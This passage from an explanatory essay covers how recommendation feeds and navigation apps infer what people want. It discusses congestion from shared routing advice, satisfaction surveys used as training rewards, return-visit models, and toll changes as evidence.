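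A company could still calculate several of these scores before launching a feed, as in the table of simulated results. If a new feed scores better by users' initial, current and expected later tastes, it doesn't matter which of these the company uses to judge it. If the feed scores well only by the tastes it creates, the company has good reason to investigate before launch.

### When everyone gets the same advice

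Navigation apps probably have less effect on what people want from a route, but they do change the traffic. IRL treats each trip as one driver choosing among roads with given travel times. This is reasonable for a single trip, since one more car makes almost no difference, but it fails when an app gives the same advice to thousands of drivers.

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a motorway and a town road. The town road always takes 25 minutes. The motorway takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 50 cars on it. In the log, half the drivers took each road, so the motorway took 20 minutes and looks 5 minutes faster than the town road.

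| Drivers on the motorway | Motorway time | Average time for all drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 500, as in the log | 20 min | 22.5 min |
| 1,000, if everyone follows the advice to take it | 30 min | 30 min |
| 750, when nobody can save time by switching | 25 min | 25 min |
| 375, the best split for drivers as a whole | 17.5 min | 22.2 min |

Even if the learned reward captured exactly how much drivers dislike each minute of travel, the advice would still make the average trip 7.5 minutes longer. Live traffic data would help, because the app would stop recommending the motorway once it was slower than the town road. That leads to the 750–250 split, which is still worse than what drivers did before. To reach the best split, the app would have to send 625 people down a road that takes 7.5 minutes longer than the alternative.

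Tran and colleagues recommend predicting the effect of new advice by putting the predicted trips onto the network, recalculating travel times and repeating until the trips and times are consistent. According to *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024), existing services keep traffic prediction separate from routing, so their forecasts leave out the effect of the routes they are about to recommend. The paper proposes feeding those routes back into the forecast.

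#### What simulations of routing apps find

Evidence on total travel time is mixed and comes largely from simulations. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut average travel time by 6.5%. It also cites research in which navigation made trips longer. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which routes close to the best overall pattern cut time lost in congestion by up to 30% and saved individual drivers one to three minutes.

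Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They varied the share of drivers who followed these routes from 0% to 100% and measured carbon dioxide emissions rather than travel time. Emissions depend partly on congestion.

In heavy traffic, emissions fell at first as more drivers used an app, but in many cases the benefit later shrank or disappeared. In Rome, most services reduced emissions most when 20% to 40% of drivers followed them, and wider use of Bing Maps eventually raised emissions by 9.1% compared with no app. In Milan, however, emissions were still 19% to 22% lower than with no app when every driver followed Google Maps or TomTom. TomTom's eco-routing followed the same general pattern as the other services, since a route that saves fuel for one driver may not do so when everyone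 takes it.

The size of these benefits depends on how well people drive without an app. In the main simulations, drivers without an app chose routes as if each road's travel time had been multiplied by a random number between 1 and 5. That is a lot of error, so the simulations may overstate how much an app helps. Upper limits of 3 and 7 gave similar results, but even 3 is high for commuters who know their city.

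Residents often complain that apps send traffic down local streets, and some of the research that Cornacchia and colleagues cite did find traffic moving from highways to local roads. In their own simulations, traffic moved the other way. In Florence, the share of emissions on motorways and other major roads rose from 18% with no app to 36% when everyone used one. Both findings could be right, because the simulations used typical traffic conditions, without the accidents and roadworks that make an app most likely to send drivers through side streets.

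### Where the loop corrects itself

Drivers can ignore the app's advice. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier studies in which 40% to 70% of drivers followed it, depending on the kind of advice. Every driver who leaves the suggested route provides evidence that the app didn't create, as happened at the gate in Nottingham. The paper also cites research in which ignoring the advice made people better off overall, because it kept them from all crowding onto the same route.

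An operator can account for how drivers respond to its recommendations when choosing them. In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether drivers would accept a route, then chose recommendations that would bring traffic closer to the best overall pattern. On a small simulated grid of streets, this reduced travel time compared with assuming that everyone would follow the recommendations. They had to assume that drivers who rejected a route were equally likely to take any of the others. A navigation company with GPS records of enough such trips could estimate those probabilities directly.

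A system that learns from drivers' behaviour is more likely to correct large errors than small ones. Drivers will soon leave a route that ends at a locked gate, but many will stay on one that is two minutes too long, especially if they don't know the area. Heavy use of a navigation app can also remove the evidence needed to correct its errors. When everyone in Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations followed the app, up to 14% fewer road segments had any traffic. If one of the unused roads improved, there would be no trip data to show it.

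Recommendation feeds get weaker corrections than navigation systems do. When a driver rejects a route, the log usually records the road she took instead. A viewer can leave useful evidence by searching for something else, following a new account or stopping using the service, but most of the time she just skips the video, which doesn't show what she would rather have seen.

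## What evidence beyond logs can reveal preferences?

When a viewer skips a video, the log doesn't show why. The company can ask her, look for signs in what she does over the following weeks, or change what she sees and compare her reactions. Each kind of evidence clears up a different ambiguity in the log but introduces its own errors.

### Did they like what they watched?

Surveys help most where behaviour looks the same but satisfaction differs. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, analysed more than two million interactions that people had rated from one to five on a large commercial platform. People tended to get further through items they rated highly, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same share of an item.

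Only about 2% of users answer these surveys, and asking about every item would annoy people, so only about one logged interaction in thousands has a rating. The researchers, most of them at Google, added a second output to the recommender that predicts the rating each user would have given. This output draws on what the recommender has learned from the much larger engagement log.

The predicted rating then becomes part of the reward for REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube had adapted for recommendation. As an invented example, suppose people watch two videos for 4 minutes each, and the predicted ratings are 4.5 and 2 out of 5. Viewing time alone gives both videos a reward of 4. Multiplying the minutes by the rating divided by 5 gives 3.6 and 1.6, so training favours the first video. The paper calls this reward shaping, but it is meant to change the best policy, whereas the shaping that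 Ng, Harada and Russell studied leaves the best policy the same.

In live tests, people had more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones. Likes also increased, although the researchers hadn't trained for them. The company still has to decide how to combine minutes with ratings. If people watch a third video for 8 minutes and rate it 2, it scores below the first video under multiplication (3.2 against 3.6) but above it under addition (10 against 8.5).

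### Who answers the survey?

Viewers who answer surveys aren't a random sample of all viewers. An earlier Google study, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), found that response rates were higher for items with higher ratings. Suppose 10,000 people enjoyed a video and 10,000 didn't. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second respond, the company gets 300 satisfied answers and 100 dissatisfied ones, and would conclude that 75% of viewers liked the video when only half did.

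The researchers' correction works like YouTube's off-policy correction. A neural network predicts how likely each person is to respond, and training weights each answer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, weighting the 300 answers by 1/0.03 and the 100 answers by 1/0.01 makes each group count as 10,000. In an A/B test, this method reduced dissatisfying experiences overall and helped most among users who rarely respond.

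The network predicts response rates from information such as a person's recent activity, the topic and the device. If the two groups in the example look the same in these respects, it predicts 2% for everyone, so the weights are equal and the estimate stays at 75%. The researchers also limited the weights to keep training stable, so some of the bias remains. A company could measure the remaining bias by paying a small random sample of users to answer every survey, although payment might affect their answers.

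### When should the company ask?

Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The question appears at the bottom of the screen only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or seen half the video, and they can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain with one tap.

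Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it fewer than 2% of the times they see it, which gives at most one answer per 10,000 views. A person who watches 100 videos a day would answer about once every 100 days. In the invented feed, detecting that people regretted all of a 0.54% gain in viewing took about 137,000 answers from each group. At Kuaishou's rates, collecting that many would take almost 1.4 billion views per group.

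In ordinary training, the clicks and watch time would swamp so few answers. Li and colleagues give the answers their own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data can't change, and train a separate satisfaction score. They then adapt *direct preference optimisation*, a method for training language models on comparisons. For each pair of videos with different answers, they add this term to the main ranking model's loss:

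−ln σ( β [ ln(π(x⁺)/q(x⁺)) − ln(π(x⁻)/q(x⁻)) ] )

Here x⁺ is the video with the better answer, x⁻ is the other video, π is the main model's output, q is the satisfaction score, and β is 0.1. The function σ converts the gap between two rewards into a logit probability. Training raises x⁺ relative to x⁻ in the main ranking, most strongly when π favours x⁺ less than q does.

In a seven-day A/B test in two settings on the platform, the changes included:

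| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The change in answers is better evidence of satisfaction than the change in watch time. But the new model had trained on answers to the same question, so the test doesn't show that people were happier by any other measure. An answer given during a video also can't show what the viewer had planned for the evening or whether she will regret how she spent it, because it records only what she wants at that moment.

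YouTube has tried asking viewers to judge videos with more hindsight. According to Arab News, it used a large, continuing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently, aiming to avoid the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. Researchers now apply surveys to AI search as well. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) combines logs of how people used AI-written search overviews with the satisfaction scores they gave, to predict the scores from behaviour.

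Netflix looks for signs of satisfaction in what members do after a recommendation. The reward is needed only in training, so it can include actions members take long afterwards. According to Netflix (2024), engineers form a hypothesis about what indicates long-term satisfaction, write a new reward, train a policy on it and run an A/B test. This process can correct a reward that promotes clickbait, but some of the feedback arrives late, and people still have to choose which later actions count.

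### Do people come back for a good reason?

Return visits are free to collect and don't require users to answer questions. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use them in *System-2 Recommenders* to separate two effects of a session. They follow Kleinberg and colleagues in assuming that people have an impulsive and a reflective side. Their main idea is that a gripping session brings people back soon, while the chance of a return visit stays higher for much longer after a useful one.

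They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The expected rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ [ m k₁ e^(−k₁τ) + u k₂ e^(−k₂τ) ]

where μ is the base rate, the sum covers all past sessions, and τ is the time since each one. The number m measures how moreish the session was and u how useful it was. Each equals the average number of extra visits that the session triggers directly through that route. The rates k₁ and k₂ control how quickly the two effects fade, and k₁ is larger.

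Suppose time is measured in days, k₁ is 4 and k₂ is 1. A session of comedy clips has m = 0.4 and u = 0.1, and a session of lectures has m = 0.1 and u = 0.4. Each session triggers 0.5 extra visits on average, so we can't distinguish them by counting visits. But the clips trigger an average of only 0.04 visits after the first day, compared with 0.15 for the lectures.

The model computes m and u from descriptions of the videos and two sets of tastes for each user, one impulsive and one reflective. Training finds the tastes that make the recorded visit times most probable. The recommender can then rank videos by the reflective tastes alone.

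Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would be enough to recover both sets of tastes if the two effects fade at different rates, the sessions are varied enough, and what a session contains doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds often break the last condition because they use recent visits to decide what to show.

The only tests so far use simulated users who follow the model exactly. When moreishness and usefulness faded at the same rate, the method couldn't separate them. The experiment that varied these rates used about a million sessions from one simulated user. A real person who opened the app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, but this assumes those users have the same tastes.

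Habit could cause a more serious error. If its effect lasts for weeks, as in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the model will count habit as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, but they expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are correlated.

Conversely, the most useful session could look like a failure, because someone who finds a job through a feed of vacancies may never need to come back. Even a company that knew m and u exactly could misuse them. To maximise total usefulness over a year, it might alternate useful sessions with moreish ones so that people come back more often.

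### What would people choose if they saw it?

Surveys and return visits don't show how someone would react to a video that the feed never offers. To find out, the company has to show the video to some people, ideally chosen at random. It then knows the exact probability of each showing, which YouTube had to estimate from the log, and can weight each reaction by the inverse of that probability.

Showing videos at random means people see some that the system predicts they will dislike. It also provides little data about each video. If a service with a billion views a day makes 1% of them random and has 10 million videos, each video gets one random view a day on average. A company would get more from each random view by choosing among videos that already look promising, but it would then learn little about the rest.

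Randomisation removes the influence of the old recommender, but it doesn't reveal why people watch. A video that keeps people wanting more does so just as much when the system picks it at random. Asking people about randomly chosen videos would address both problems, but it would yield even fewer answers.

### Tolls and closures

A change in tolls can separate causes that always occur together in a navigation log. In the toll example, drivers seemed to treat the toll as equal to 5.6 minutes of driving. Suppose the toll road also goes through a long tunnel, which some drivers dislike. Every logged trip with the toll also includes the tunnel, so the 1.43 points could be due to either.

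Now the operator removes the toll, and the number of drivers who take the road on trip A rises from 40 to 55 in 100. The logarithm of the ratio between the two roads' shares rises from ln(40/60), or −0.405, to ln(55/45), or 0.201. The toll therefore accounts for 0.61 points, or 2.4 minutes, and the tunnel for the other 0.82. An analyst who had attributed the whole effect to the toll would have predicted 74 drivers in 100.

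Other things may have changed in the same month. If the share of drivers choosing a similar road that kept its toll rose from 40 to 44 in 100, 0.16 of the 0.61 points probably reflects something else, such as the season. That leaves 0.44 points, or 1.7 minutes. But free roads also attract traffic. If the extra cars cut the time saved from 4 minutes to 3, that would have lowered the road's reward by 0.26 points and hidden part of the toll's effect. Adding back the 0.26 points gives 0.70 points, or 2.7 minutes.

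A road closure provides a different kind of evidence because it makes drivers try roads they would otherwise ignore. If 100 drivers used a bridge before it closed for a month and only 80 return when it reopens, some of the other 20 may have discovered a better route, while others may have formed a new habit. Asking them and checking whether their new routes are faster would help tell these explanations apart.

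Evidence from real interventions, such as tolls and road closures, is scarce. Tran and colleagues conclude that transport research has demonstrated large-scale route prediction much better than it has tested responses to actual interventions. None of the results they list from 12 representative studies is a successful prediction of how travellers responded to a real toll or closure. Operators can't easily assign tolls at random, and closures happen where roads need repair, so researchers often have to use whatever changes occur.

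### Keeping limits and trade-offs visible

Evidence from a price change is useful only if the reward has somewhere to put it. Google's separate number for each road connection would simply absorb the toll and the tunnel together. Tran and colleagues propose a hybrid reward:

r = b·x + g(z)

The first part is a weighted sum of things that a planner may want to change, such as travel time and tolls. The analyst can constrain the signs of the weights so that a higher toll never makes a road more attractive. The second part, g, is a neural network that uses other information, such as the road's surroundings, to learn what the weighted sum doesn't capture.

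The log from before the toll ended doesn't show how to divide the 1.43 points between the toll's weight and g. A toll weight of −1.43 with g at 0 fits as well as a toll weight of 0 with g at −1.43 for the tunnel road, but the first predicts 74 drivers on trip A after the toll ends and the second predicts 40. Tran and colleagues suggest penalising g when it duplicates the first part, or fitting the two parts in stages. These methods produce a single answer but don't show that it is right. Leaving aside the season and the extra traffic, only a toll weight of −0.61 with g at −0.82 for the tunnel road fits the logs from both before and after the toll ended.

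Neither part should include limits on what people can do. In their study of daily schedules in Singapore, Liang and colleagues use an *action mask*, a rule that removes impossible actions before the model assigns probabilities. Someone at work can stay there or start travelling, and only someone who is travelling can begin a new activity. The model therefore doesn't have to learn a large penalty for impossible actions, such as switching from work to shopping without travelling.

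But the mask covers only this basic logic. The reward also depends on traits such as age, income and gender, so it can represent a constraint as a preference. As Tran and colleagues point out, an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport, which a survey or an accessibility audit could reveal.

A *constrained Markov decision process* is one way to handle limits on totals that build up over time. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget. Because the budget only has to hold on average, this suits a driver who wants to average no more than €40 a month on tolls, but not an electric car's battery, which has to last on every trip.

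Combining surveys with GPS traces raises the same problem Kuaishou had with its questionnaire. If every record counted equally, 5,000 household interviews would have almost no influence beside 110 million trips. Tran and colleagues recommend adjusting the weight of each source and then testing the model on a survey that wasn't used to train it.

### Can people just say what they want?

A driver can tell an app to avoid tolls, but the instruction is ambiguous. She may mean she never wants to pay one, which is a limit, or she would pay €2 to save an hour, which is a trade-off. If she says she would drive up to 10 minutes longer to avoid a toll, the app can set the penalty at 10 × 0.256, or 2.56 points. That is much more than the 1.43 points estimated from the log or the 0.61 estimated from the end of the toll.

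It isn't obvious which figure to trust. The driver may have exaggerated because the question was hypothetical, or she may dislike tolls more than most people do. Answers also depend on how the question is asked, as in the survey with the mock navigation screen.

Language models make it practical to accept much more detailed requests. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is a method for controlling recommender systems in ordinary language. If a user asked for "less celebrity gossip, more about gardening", a language model could estimate how well each post fits the request, and a weighted score like X's could include that estimate as one more term. The company would still choose the term's weight, and if it were small, the request would make little difference.

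Users could also correct a written profile. In principle, a shopper could read the statements that Chen and colleagues' system generates about her and delete the wrong ones. She could not do this if her preferences were stored only as a list of numbers inside a neural network. But Chen and colleagues warn that language models tend to rely on stereotypes and can give different answers when someone rewords the prompt.

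For travel, Tran and colleagues recommend having the language model fill in fixed fields, such as "no narrow roads" or "arrive by 8:30", and having an ordinary solver choose the route. This prevents the model from inventing a road, though it can still misread the request. They also cite a study in which a language model predicted travel choices competitively when there were few labelled examples, but its advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

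There seems to be no published test of whether people's written wishes predict how satisfied they will be weeks later. A company could run one by asking users to describe the feed they want, then having a language model build that feed for a random half of them. After a month, the company would ask both groups how much of their viewing they were glad of. If the answers were the same, the users might have misjudged what they wanted, or the model might have built the wrong feeds. Adding a third group, with feeds built by human editors from users' descriptions, would help to distinguish these explanations.
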